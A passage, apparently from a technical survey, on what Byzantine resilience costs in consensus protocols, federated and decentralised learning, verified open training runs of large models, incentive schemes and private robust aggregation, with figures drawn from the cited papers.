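| HotStuff, standard | 365 ms | 15,000 |
| HotStuff, batches sent separately | 333 ms | 189,000 |
| Bullshark | 592 ms | about 234,000 |

Bullshark belongs to a family of protocols that recover well from blips but need up to 12 message delays to commit a request. Aardvark gave up peak speed for steadiness, whereas Autobahn improves both speed and steadiness by removing an unnecessary dependence between two tasks. Autobahn's tests covered crashes and network splits, but not the range of hostile behaviour that Clement and colleagues tried.

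Autobahn also has a fast path that takes four message delays instead of six. Switching it off added only 40 milliseconds of latency, less than a message's round trip across the country. The fast path has to wait for every server, including the most distant, while the slow path can proceed before the last replies arrive. Counting message delays therefore overstates the time a fast path saves when servers are far apart.

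### Ledger protocols in 2025 and 2026

Blockchains are replicated ledgers whose servers, called validators, often belong to strangers on different continents. Users wait for finality, the point after which no one can reverse a transaction, so developers have returned to fast paths to shorten the wait. Ethereum's *Protocol Consensus* lists Alpenglow, Kudzu, Hydrangea and Minimmit among recent protocols that can finalise transactions after one round of voting.

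Alpenglow is in use on Solana, a large public blockchain. According to Radar Digital's *Solana activates Alpenglow and replaces TowerBFT on mainnet* (2026), Alpenglow's voting protocol, Votor, took over on 21 October 2026. Validators' votes are weighted by their stake, the currency they commit to the system. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure provider, describes two voting paths that run at the same time. A block becomes final after one round if validators with at least 80% of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds if validators with at least 60% take part in each.

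Solana's target is finality in 150 milliseconds, compared with 12.8 seconds under the old protocol. Radar Digital notes that sustained performance had yet to be measured. Most of the intended saving comes from dropping the old protocol's wait for about 32 further blocks, which took 12.8 seconds at 400 milliseconds each. Solana's *Live on Mainnet* reports that a separate change had cut the block interval to 200 milliseconds by October 2026, which would have halved the wait anyway. Within the new protocol, the fast path saves only one round of voting.

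An open network gets a fast path by tolerating a smaller share of attackers. It cannot simply add servers instead, because attackers can join as well. *FinWhale* (2026) states that Kudzu, an academic protocol closely related to Alpenglow, requires n = 3f + 2p + 1 validators, where f is the number of attackers tolerated and p is the number of validators that may fail without disabling the fast path. If p is 20% of the total, f has to be just under 20%, compared with just under a third for PBFT.

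Protocols that need at least 5f + 1 servers have a similar limit. *Fast Tendermint* (Vander Vos and Cason, 2026) merges the two voting steps of a widely deployed protocol into one, which reduces the message delays from three to two. *Minimmit* (Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady, 2025) lets the next leader start after fewer votes than finality requires. In a simulated network of 50 servers in ten regions, this shortened the time between leaders by 23.1% and transaction delay by 10.7%, compared with the best existing two-round protocol.

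Running both paths at once, as Alpenglow does, also reduces what an attacker gains by forcing validators to rely on the slower path, because they don't have to detect a failure before starting it. Attackers with more than 20% of the stake can stop the fast path from completing by withholding their votes, but if the leader is honest and 60% of the stake still votes promptly, the block needs only one more round.

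## Can a learning system detect an attack and defend itself only then?

A learning system can sometimes detect an attack and defend itself only then. Replicated servers can leave their fast path when two answers differ, but in model training honest messages normally differ, so a server has to judge whether they differ more than they should. It can judge this well if honest participants have similar data, or if it has some trustworthy data of its own. Detection still takes time, and an attacker can exploit the delay. Without similar or trusted data, the server cannot detect some attacks, because they produce the same messages as honest participation.

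### A quick check before a strict filter

Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that attacks on real systems are infrequent, while a permanent defence can lower accuracy in every round. Their design, CustodianFL, runs a quick check in each round and applies a strict filter only if the check finds something suspicious.

The check uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' parameters point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The server compares each participant's new model with the last shared model and with that participant's previous model. If any similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5, the server runs the filter. The filter measures each model's distance from the last shared model, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, and removes every model farther away than μ + λσ. If no similarity is below the threshold,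 the server takes a plain average.

If the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of removing an honest participant is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

For λ = 3, a common choice in outlier detection, this is about 0.15%. But Han and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5 in tests where 40% of participants were attackers, and they kept that value for later experiments. This low value works during an attack because the attackers' distant models raise both μ and σ. When attackers sent random parameters, the filter removed all 400 false models and no honest ones.

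With λ = 0.5 and no attackers, the filter would remove about three in ten honest participants, assuming a bell curve. The performance lost when there are no attackers therefore depends on how often the quick check raises a false alarm. In a test with four attackers among ten participants, the check was right at least 93% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, but this test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate when there are no attackers. False alarms also affect participants unequally, because those with unusual data tend to be farthest from the shared model and are therefore removed first.

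### Evidence that builds up over many rounds

A careful attacker may look ordinary in any single round but, like the 20 colluders in the earlier example, becomes detectable over many rounds. After 100 rounds, a participant who is always one standard deviation too high has a total error of 100 standard deviations, compared with about 10 for an honest participant whose errors are random.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces SafeguardSGD, a defence based on this difference. The server keeps running totals of each participant's gradients over a short and a long window of rounds. It looks for a participant whose totals are close to those of more than half the group, and permanently removes anyone whose totals are too far from that participant's. It then takes the plain average of the remaining participants' gradients. The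 permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length, as the random error in honest participants' totals does.

If more than half the participants are honest, all draw on the same data source and their random errors are bounded, the method keeps every honest participant with high probability. Some attackers may stay too, but only if they keep their totals close to the honest ones, which limits the damage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training rounds is proportional to α² + 1/n, where α is the share of Byzantine participants and n is the number of participants. For 100 participants, this expression equals 0.01 with no attackers, 0.02 with ten and 0.10 with 30. With no attackers, the number of rounds is of the same order as for plain averaging, so in theory the defence adds almost no extra training.

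### Exclude the liars, then average normally

A robust rule that stays on throughout training can leave a permanent error. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, use one only until they have identified the liars. Their method works in a peer-to-peer network and tests each participant once:

1. Participants train for a while with an existing robust method.
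2. Each participant takes data it has set aside, splits them at random into two halves, computes a gradient from each half and sends both to its neighbours.
3. Each participant computes a robust average of its neighbours' first gradients. It then scores each neighbour by multiplying together (as an inner product) the two gradients' deviations from that average.
4. It stops listening to neighbours whose scores exceed a threshold, and training continues with ordinary averaging.

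An honest neighbour's second deviation is random and independent of its first, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A liar's two gradients are wrong in the same direction, which gives a large positive score. Large negative scores therefore come from honest neighbours, and about as many honest neighbours should have equally large positive scores. If 15 neighbours score above 5 and three score below −5, about three of the 15, or 20%, are probably honest. The method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated percentage within a set limit, which was 20% in the experiments.

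The table shows results on MNIST digits with 150 participants, 30 of them Byzantine. The Byzantine participants either trained on pictures that were mostly noise or sent the reverse of the honest participants' average gradient. UBAR, IOS and BALANCE are existing robust methods.

| Robust method | Noisy pictures: accuracy, method kept on | Noisy pictures: accuracy after exclusion | Noisy pictures: honest share of those excluded | Reversed gradients: accuracy, method kept on | Reversed gradients: accuracy after exclusion | Reversed gradients: honest share of those excluded |
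|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 93.3% | 97.2% | 3.6% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 21.7% |
| IOS | 95.2% | 97.4% | 39.9% | 10.9% | 97.4% | 11.3% |
| BALANCE | 86.5% | 97.1% | 5.4% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 16.8% |

Each participant had about 75 neighbours, about 15 of them Byzantine. If 17% of the neighbours it excluded were honest, it had wrongly dropped about three of its 60 honest neighbours. If 40% were honest, it had wrongly dropped about ten. Accuracy hardly suffered, because the remaining honest neighbours had the same kind of data.

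Failing to detect a Byzantine participant did far more damage. When only 10% of participants were Byzantine and sent reversed gradients, participants who had warmed up with UBAR or IOS found all their Byzantine neighbours at least 99.7% of the time. Yet accuracy averaged about 79% over five runs, compared with over 97% when 20% were Byzantine, probably because one run failed completely. After the test, participants use a plain average, which has no protection against a Byzantine neighbour that passed.

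Zhang and colleagues report no run without attackers, but the threshold rule implies that such a run would have some false exclusions. If everyone is honest, the score with the largest absolute value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the rule excludes that neighbour if it is positive. Each participant would therefore drop at least one honest neighbour slightly more than half the time, and between one and two on average. Losing two of 75 similar neighbours should make little difference. The paper proves a much weaker limit, which with few attackers allows each participant up to 2(log m)³ false exclusions, where m is the size of the network. For 150 participants, that is about 250.

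The method assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. The paper leaves open how to handle dissimilar data and whether repeated tests could catch participants who start lying after the first test.

### Scoring participants on trusted data

A server with a few trustworthy examples can use them to test how each participant's gradient would affect the model. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) weights each participant according to how much its gradient alone would reduce the model's loss on these examples. If three gradients would change the loss by −0.3, −0.1 and +0.2, their new weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

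An honest participant's gradient from a small batch can raise the trial loss by chance, so Bant blends each participant's new weight with its weights from earlier rounds. This blending also lets a Byzantine participant keep some of its weight during an attack. Bant therefore ignores any gradient that raises the trial loss in the current round, whatever its sender's weight.

One variant, AutoBant, searches for the set of weights that together give the lowest trial loss. The other, SimBant, compares the outputs of each participant's updated model with those of a model the server updated using its own data. All three methods need only one honest participant, which can be the server, whereas SafeguardSGD needs an honest majority.

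In the main test, a model learned to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, from recordings held by five hospitals. The trial set was 100 recordings from a public dataset. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In the last column, attackers hide their messages within the normal spread.

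| Method | No attack | Three of five flip labels | Three of five send random gradients | Four of five send reversed gradients | Two of five hide in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.811 | 0.041 | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.123 |
| SafeguardSGD | 0.821 | 0.123 | 0.124 | 0.082 | 0.123 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.808 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.594 |
| Bant | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.770 |
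| AutoBant | 0.781 | 0.276 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.585 |
| SimBant | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.783 | 0.705 |

Most scores have an uncertainty of about 0.02, so Bant shows no measurable loss in performance when there is no attack, and AutoBant's shortfall of 0.03 may be due to chance. SafeguardSGD failed even with an honest majority (last column). Molodtsov and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to parameter settings. Differences between the hospitals' data, which its theory does not allow for, may also have contributed.

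Trusted data do not guarantee a good defence. Zeno, an older method that also uses a trial set but needs to know the number of attackers, scored 0.787 without an attack and at most 0.110 under any of these four attacks. Bant's guarantee is also limited, because its bound on the squared gradient includes a term 3δ₁, where δ₁ measures how far honest gradients differ at the best model. This term remains however long training runs, even when there are no attackers.

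### Choosing a defence in each round

A server can also use trusted examples to choose between aggregation rules instead of judging participants. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the server applies several rules to the same messages in every round, tests each resulting model on about 100 examples and keeps the best one. This choice does not require knowing how many attackers there are or what they are doing, though some of the rules, such as the trimmed mean, still need a value of f̂.

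Yue and colleagues tested this with 30 participants on clothing images, CIFAR-10 images and smartphone movement data. No single rule was best against every attack, and each fixed rule collapsed under at least one. The hybrid avoided these collapses and had the best average accuracy. Choosing a rule at random often failed badly. With only ten test examples, the server sometimes did worse than random choice because it picked rules that happened to suit those ten. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 helped only slightly.

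How much performance is lost when there is no attack depends on which rules the server can choose from. If plain averaging is one of them, the server can select it whenever it gives the best model. The main experiments used six robust rules but not plain averaging, so even a perfect choice could do no better than the best of those six. A later experiment, which varied the number of available rules, included plain averaging.

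The hybrid requires extra computation in every round. On CIFAR-10, aggregation took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Krum alone, although running the rules in parallel would shorten this. The hybrid is not secure against an attacker who adapts to it, since an attack designed against it in the same paper lowered accuracy by 8–10% more than existing attacks.

### The price of a late alarm

Whether to switch a defence on only during attacks depends mainly on how often attacks occur and how long they take to detect. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

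Suppose a permanent defence blocks every attack but lowers accuracy by 2 points in every round. A switched defence raises a false alarm in 5% of rounds without an attack and lowers accuracy by 2 points in each of them, an average loss of 0.1 points per round. With the switched defence, each attack also lowers accuracy by 60 points for ten rounds before the server detects it, a total loss of 600 points. This averages 0.6 points per round if there is one attack every 1,000 rounds, and 3 points if there is one every 200.

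| Defence | Loss per round, no attacks | One attack per 1,000 rounds | One attack per 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Switched, detection in ten rounds | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Switched, detection in five rounds | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Switched after ten rounds, plus a cheap permanent limit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If detection takes ten rounds, the switched defence is better when attacks are more than about 316 rounds apart. Detection in five rounds halves that interval. That speed is realistic in some settings. Konstantinidis and colleagues detected all their weaker attackers in about five rounds by giving the same task to several machines.

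The last row adds a loose, always-on limit on message length. The limit lowers performance by 0.2 points per round and reduces the damage before detection from 60 points to 10. This combination beats the permanent defence in all three columns, because a limit loose enough to affect few honest messages can still stop the most destructive attacks.

### Attackers who wait

The calculation treats attacks as random events, but an attacker can choose when to strike. Suppose the defence switches off after ten quiet rounds. An attacker who knows this can attack for ten rounds, pause for ten while the defence is on, and start again. The average loss is then 31 points per round. If the server keeps the defence on for 1,000 rounds after a confirmed attack, the average loss from the same strategy falls to 2.6 points per round. The server needs stronger evidence for this long response than for an ordinary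 alarm, because if every false alarm triggered it, the defence would be on about 98% of the time.

Excluding the attacker permanently involves less overhead if it cannot return under a new name. But an attacker can build up a good record before attacking. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out this weakness of reputation schemes. Suppose a participant's reputation in each round is 90% of its old value, plus 0.1 if its message passes a test. A perfect reputation of 1 then drops below one half after seven failures in a row. If the old value counts for 99% and a pass adds 0.01, this takes 69 failures.

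A long memory helps honest participants by keeping their reputations steadier. With false alarms in 5% of rounds, an honest participant's reputation averages 0.95 under either formula, but it typically varies by 0.05 with the short memory and by less than 0.02 with the long one. Memory can also expose subtle attackers. In a test from *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a fifth of participants sent false messages that stayed within the spread of honest ones. Averaging weighted by long-term reputation reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Krum.

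Trust that rises slowly and falls quickly gives much of the benefit of both constant defence and defence only after detection. If a newcomer's weight rises steadily from zero to full over 200 rounds, an attacker must contribute honestly for a long time before it can do much harm, while an honest newcomer loses the equivalent of 100 rounds of contributions. *FLARE* (2025) reduces the weight of suspicious participants instead of removing them, which makes mistakes less harmful, and it tightens its threshold after recent attacks. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) keeps a running estimate of each participant's trustworthiness and uses it to choose the defence.

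A reputation score is only as reliable as the test used to assign it. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) found in simulations over 50 rounds that one scheme gave malicious participants reputations as high as 0.85 when participants had dissimilar data.

### When an honest participant looks like a liar

In the earlier example of nine zeros and seven ones, the server cannot determine from one round whether the seven are honest. If everyone sends the same messages in every round, a longer record adds no information, so the server can never determine this from the messages alone.

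When honest participants have different data, more evidence can make false exclusion more likely. Suppose an honest participant's rare data put its messages half a standard deviation above the average. Nobody would notice this in one round. After 100 rounds, its total is off by about 50 single-round standard deviations, while the totals of participants with typical data are off by about 10, and a test like SafeguardSGD's could permanently remove the participant. The split-sample test has the same weakness, because rare data shift both gradients in the same direction, and larger samples make that shift easier to detect.

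Trusted data can resolve the ambiguity by giving the server information that the messages lack. In the earlier example with one parameter, nine participants had the loss w² and seven had (w + 1)², so the best shared value was −7/16. Suppose the server's trial set has the same nine-to-seven mix. At w = 0, the nine send a gradient of zero and the seven send one that reduces the trial loss. Bant gives all the weight to the seven, and the model moves towards −7/16. If the trial set contains only data like the majority's, the seven gradients raise the trial loss, so Bant gives them no weight and the model stays at 0, as it does with a heavily trimmed mean.

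A small trial set can leave out a minority. If 1% of cases belong to a rare class, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A participant who mainly contributes knowledge of that class may then get little or no weight.

Representative trusted data are often unavailable. Many groups train together because they cannot pool their data, and Molodtsov and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a server to hold a sample from every participant. Their method instead assumes that honest participants have similar data. Yue and colleagues left out defences that compare participants with a reference gradient, because dissimilar data make the reference unreliable. A public dataset can substitute for trusted data if it resembles the participants' data, as the heart recordings apparently did. Otherwise the server needs other outside evidence, such as a repeated computation or,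 among robots, the physical properties of a radio signal.

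## Can checking participants' work replace distrust of their results?

Checking can replace distrust if somebody else can repeat the work. Once a server has confirmed that a participant computed its gradient correctly, the server can give the participant's message full weight, even if it is unusual. The average then stays exact, and the defence adds computing time instead of reducing accuracy. In one open training run of a large model, the participants' side of such checks had a measured overhead of about 1%. But repeating the work requires access to the data, which many groups cannot share.

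### Copies, votes and audits

Suppose a server owns the training data and hands out batches to participants. Let f be the number of Byzantine participants the designer plans for, as in the section on replicated servers. If 2f + 1 participants compute the gradient of each batch, at least f + 1 copies are correct, so a majority vote recovers the exact gradient. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes an earlier system, DRACO, that works this way. With f = 2, it takes five times the work of undefended training. With 16 participants and f = 7, every task takes 15 copies, so the whole group trains barely faster than one machine.

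In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) start by giving each task to only f + 1 participants. At least one of them is honest, so if their answers all match, the answer is right. If the answers differ, f more participants repeat the task. The majority answer among the 2f + 1 is then right, and the server excludes the participants who gave a different one. Every mismatch exposes at least one liar, so the server needs the extra answers in at most f rounds. Any scheme that guarantees the exact answer in every round needs at least f + 1 copies of each task.

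Random audits do not provide that guarantee. Each participant computes only its own batch. After the messages arrive, the server chooses with probability q to check the round. A check adds f copies of each task, so the expected work without faults is 1 + qf computations per task.

| Scheme | Work without faults | With f = 2 and q = 0.05 | False gradients each liar gets into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
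| Majority vote | 2f + 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Matching copies, more on a mismatch | f + 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Random audits | 1 + qf | 1.10 | 19 on average |

Each false message has a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so a dishonest participant sends an average of 19 undetected before the server excludes it. Lying less often spreads these messages over a longer period but does not change the average.

In an unaudited round, the server takes an unprotected plain average. Gupta and Vaidya reason that training still ends at the right model, because gradient descent recovers from any position once the liars are gone or have stopped lying. But recovery takes further rounds, so a liar that waits for the last round has a 95% chance of doing lasting damage. Auditing all of the last 1% of rounds would add about 2% to the work when f = 2. In earlier rounds, a loose limit on message length, like the one in the previous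 section's switched defence, would limit the damage from the worst messages.

Gupta and Vaidya also suggest auditing more often while the training loss is high. An attack that raises the loss then triggers more audits, but an attacker who doesn't noticeably raise it near the end of training faces the fewest.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy accept a few wrong gradients in return for fewer copies. For example, suppose 15 participants share 25 tasks, with three copies of each task. If the same three participants always work as a group, two colluders in one group can outvote the third on all five of its tasks. ByzShield spreads the tasks so that any two participants share at most one, which is then the only task the two colluders can corrupt. The server then takes a median over the 25 results. Using a median brings back some of its loss, but the batches come from the same dataset, so the honest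 results differ only by chance.

### Honest machines that disagree

Voting is simplest when honest copies match exactly, but graphics processors (GPUs) often produce copies that differ. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes, such as different GPU models, software versions and ways of splitting a model across processors. Small differences can grow over the long chain of computations in a language model.

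A server that required exact equality would accuse honest participants whose hardware produced slightly different results. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that all honest machines in their system returned identical gradients, which is practical in one data centre but not among strangers with different hardware. The alternative is to accept differences below some tolerance, but a dishonest participant could then alter its results by up to that amount without being caught.

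### Proofs and fingerprints

A cryptographic proof of computation certifies that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output. Forging one is infeasible, so the verifier need not trust the machine that did the work. However, producing such a proof for a large language model takes far too long for routine use. According to figures cited by Ong and colleagues, zkLLM takes about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Each token (word fragment) of output requires one pass, so proving a 2,000-token response would take about three weeks. Most of these methods also restrict the operations a model can use and rule out the fast software that providers normally run.

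TOPLOC uses a fingerprint instead of a proof. While a participant's machine generates text, it records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It encodes them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full set of numbers. A verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating because the verifier can process all the tokens at once, whereas the participant had to produce them one by one.

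The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 queries, the exponent (the part of a number that gives its order of magnitude) matched in 99.5% of the 128 largest values but in only about 91% of all values. The verifier tolerates up to 38 mismatched exponents out of 128 and small differences in the remaining digits. In the experiments, every honest computation passed, across several kinds of GPU and software, and the method caught every substituted model, altered prompt and reduced precision. These are shortcuts that a provider would take to save money. An attacker who made tiny changes to stay within the tolerance would be a harder test.

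### Open training runs of large models

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used TOPLOC while training a 32-billion-parameter model with help from anyone who wanted to contribute. The volunteers' machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on those answers and whether each had earned a reward. Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. Producing the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%. Trusted validators usually checked random subsets of the answers within a minute, whereas it took 22 to 29 minutes to collect enough answers for one training step.

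A fingerprint shows that a text passed through the right model, but not that the model wrote it, so INTELLECT-2 has further checks. A fixed formula chooses each volunteer's problems, so nobody can pick the easy ones. A statistical test checks for text written by a smaller model. To stop volunteers from cutting answers short, the validators reject an answer if the model gave its end marker a probability of 0.1 or less. This rule can also reject honest work, because an unlikely end marker is occasionally drawn by chance.

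Checking the volunteers' work still leaves some need for trust. The project's own servers train the model, distribute its weights, assign the tasks and validate the answers. The volunteers' machines also run the generated programs to see whether they pass their tests, and the only check the paper lists for the reported rewards is that they lie within set bounds. A volunteer could generate an answer honestly, report that a failed program succeeded, and still pass that check.

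Later runs moved more of the training itself onto participants' machines. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 participants, none of whom needed approval to join. In each round, a validator scores a sample of the updates by how much they reduce the model's loss, much as Bant does with its trusted examples. It also compares how much an update reduces the loss on the data assigned to the participant who sent it and on other data. An update that helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because this suggests that the participant copied someone else's work. The system then rescales the chosen updates so that none is unusually large, and takes a plain average.

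On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of the updates went into the model, so about 31% of the submitted work had no direct effect on it. The defence doesn't account for all of this, because the organisers capped the number of contributors at 20 and kept spare participants to replace any who left, and some of the rejected updates were probably bad. The paper's figure of 94.5% for computing efficiency is the share of time spent computing, with 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, and doesn't reflect the unused updates. The finished model scored about as well on several standard tests as Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, but the two were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks.

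In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. The operator ran the first and last stages, and 330 contributors' machines ran the middle ones. An admission service verifies each newcomer's software package to prevent malicious behaviour. This takes almost no computing during training, but it works only if the machine runs the package it presented, which its owner controls. The run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised one. Slow internet connections and machines joining and leaving partly explain the gap, so it does not measure how much checking slowed training.

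Recomputation checks only that a participant processed its data correctly. If a web page in the training set includes false statements or a backdoor's trigger, a machine that processes it faithfully still passes. Recomputation can therefore limit a Byzantine participant to poisoning data. If the server also assigns the data, the participant cannot choose poisoned examples, and an attacker has to plant them in the public source instead. A loss test like Covenant's can catch an update computed from poisoned data only if the harm shows up on the validator's own examples.

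### Pay and penalties

Most cheats in an open network probably want to be paid for work they have not done. Let c be a participant's computing cost for a task, R the pay and any deposit it loses if an audit catches it cheating, and q the probability of being caught. A participant that skips the work saves c but loses R with probability q, so honesty is the better choice only if qR is greater than c. If q is 0.05, R must be more than 20 times c.

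Rare audits thus save computing but require large deposits, which keep out participants with little money. False alarms also cost honest participants money, however rare the audits are. If audits wrongly reject a share a of the honest work they check, an honest participant loses qaR per task on average, which is at least a × c. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore costs honest participants, on average, at least 1% of the cost of their work. INTELLECT-2 expels senders of rejected files and confiscates their funds, so an honest volunteer with a corrupted copy of the model would be punished like a cheat. To prevent this, each volunteer's machine checks its copy against a checksum before it starts.

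Badly designed pay can reduce cooperation even without an attacker. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that an earlier network paid only the participant with the best model, which encouraged participants to hoard models. IOTA instead pays each participant in proportion to its measured work. There is little evidence on how well such schemes withstand real adversaries. *MAGNET* (2026), for example, describes a complete system of rewards and penalties that has passed software tests but has not yet faced hostile participants on a public network.

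Some work, such as summarising an article, has no single right answer to recompute. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulate a network in which several evaluators score each output and earn rewards for agreeing with the consensus. An evaluator that disagrees loses pay even if it is right, and the study found that on some tasks certain evaluators tended to score worse outputs higher. Using more evaluators per output lowered their rewards and made those rewards less predictable.

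### When most participants are dishonest

Majority votes, medians and trimmed means all fail once liars are in the majority. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) shows that payment can keep training going even then, if the liars want the money. All participants estimate the same gradient, and honest estimates are off by at most Δ. In each round the server announces a threshold η and accepts the reports only if every two are within ηΔ of each other. If it accepts them, it pays everyone and updates the model. Otherwise it pays nobody and leaves the model unchanged.

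A greedy liar has to keep its error small enough to be accepted. With one honest participant and one liar, the average of two accepted reports can be off by at most (η + 2)Δ/2, which is 6Δ when the acceptance threshold η is 10 and 31Δ when it is 60. In a test on a simple function, progress under the loose threshold of 60 was fast at first but stalled at a high error. Progress under the strict threshold of 10 started slowly because the server rejected many rounds, but the final error was lower.

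VISTA starts with a loose threshold, while the true gradient is large compared with the lies, and tightens it as the model improves. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that its long-run convergence rate matches that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. When nobody lies, two reports differ by at most 2Δ and the threshold never goes below η = 2, so the server accepts every round. The main overhead is then that all participants work on the same gradient.

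The guarantee assumes that liars care about pay and think only about the current round. One participant who wanted to stop the training and did not mind earning nothing could block every update by sending a distant report each time. The honest error must also have a known limit. If participants held different data, Δ would have to cover those differences too, which would let liars distort their reports more.

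### How privacy gets in the way of checking

An auditor who repeats a hospital's computation has to see the patients' records. Even without an audit, gradients can reveal the data behind them, so participants often add random noise to their messages. The standard measure of this protection is differential privacy, which limits how much the presence of any one record can change the probability of what an observer sees. A smaller limit, written ε, means stronger privacy.

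The noise can be much larger than the message. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the standard deviation of the noise in each position of the gradient as

2C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

where C is the greatest length of one example's gradient, T is the number of rounds, m is the number of examples each participant holds and δ is a small allowed probability of failure. For C = 1, T = 1,000, m = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 0.3. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise then has a total length of about 30, while the gradient's length is at most 1.

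A plain average over 100 participants reduces the noise to a length of about 3. With a robust rule, the noise also spreads the honest messages further apart, which increases the rule's permitted error. Researchers call this a trilemma between privacy, robustness and accuracy, because using noise and a robust rule together adds an error that neither causes alone. Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, found the same conflict in networks without a server. Their bound on a rule's error grows with the largest distance between an honest message and a weighted average of the honest messages, and noise increases that distance whether or not anyone is lying.

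Boudou and colleagues show that the conflict only partly applies to the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. When privacy is weak, adding noise widens the worst-case gap under attack. Once there is enough noise that attackers can no longer tell whether a particular record was in the data, adding more narrows the gap. The narrower gap is of limited value, because a model that has learned little from very noisy messages performs about equally badly on both.

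Payment can worsen the conflict. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes WinFLoRA, a scheme that gives more weight to updates with less noise. This improves the shared model and rewards participants who can reveal more, but those with the strictest privacy needs, such as hospitals, have the least influence.

### A median that nobody can look inside

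Participants can avoid most of the noise by adding it once, after combining their messages. For a plain average over 100 participants, this gives the same privacy with a tenth as much noise in the result. The individual messages must stay secret until then, so the participants have to run the robust rule on encrypted or divided data, where sorting and comparing numbers is very slow.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a median by counting instead of sorting. With the ten thermometers and a possible range of 16 to 24 degrees, each participant first checks whether its reading is at most 20. Six answer yes, so the search continues below 20. No reading is at most 18 and one is at most 19, which leaves the range from 19 to 20. Further questions narrow the range to 19.8, the upper of the two middle readings. Each participant makes the comparison privately and splits its yes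 or no into secret shares for a small committee. The committees confirm that every answer is a valid yes or no, so a lying participant can change each count by at most one. They then add up the answers and reveal only the total, with noise added.

Giskard tolerates just under a quarter of participants being Byzantine. It needs far less traffic than earlier designs, but still an enormous amount. To compute the median of a single number while tolerating 10% Byzantine participants, the busiest of 1,000 participants sends and receives up to 392 gigabytes, which takes about 52 minutes at one gigabit per second. With a million participants, the figure is 1.99 terabytes, and it ranges from 146 gigabytes when the system is set to tolerate 5% to 3.09 petabytes at 20%. A rival design that gives all the work to one committee needs 45.3 terabytes at 5%. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters,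 and participants incur it in every round, even when there is no attack.

Touat and colleagues tested accuracy separately, by simulating the noise without the encryption. With 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, and a weak privacy setting of ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy on handwritten characters under one strong attack, compared with 16.0% for the best alternative that added noise to each message. All the accuracy tests included attackers, so they do not measure how much accuracy Giskard loses when there are none. The private median also loses accuracy when participants' data are dissimilar, as the ordinary median does.

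## What does resilience cost networks of robots, vehicles and sensors?

A drone or a battery-powered sensor cannot exchange gigabytes to agree on one number, so designers of such networks use much simpler defences. Each device receives only its neighbours' latest values and must decide immediately how much to rely on them. Even when no device sends false values, these defences bias the result, slow agreement and require more radio links. In one kind of densely connected network, they prevent agreement.

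### Dropping the extremes

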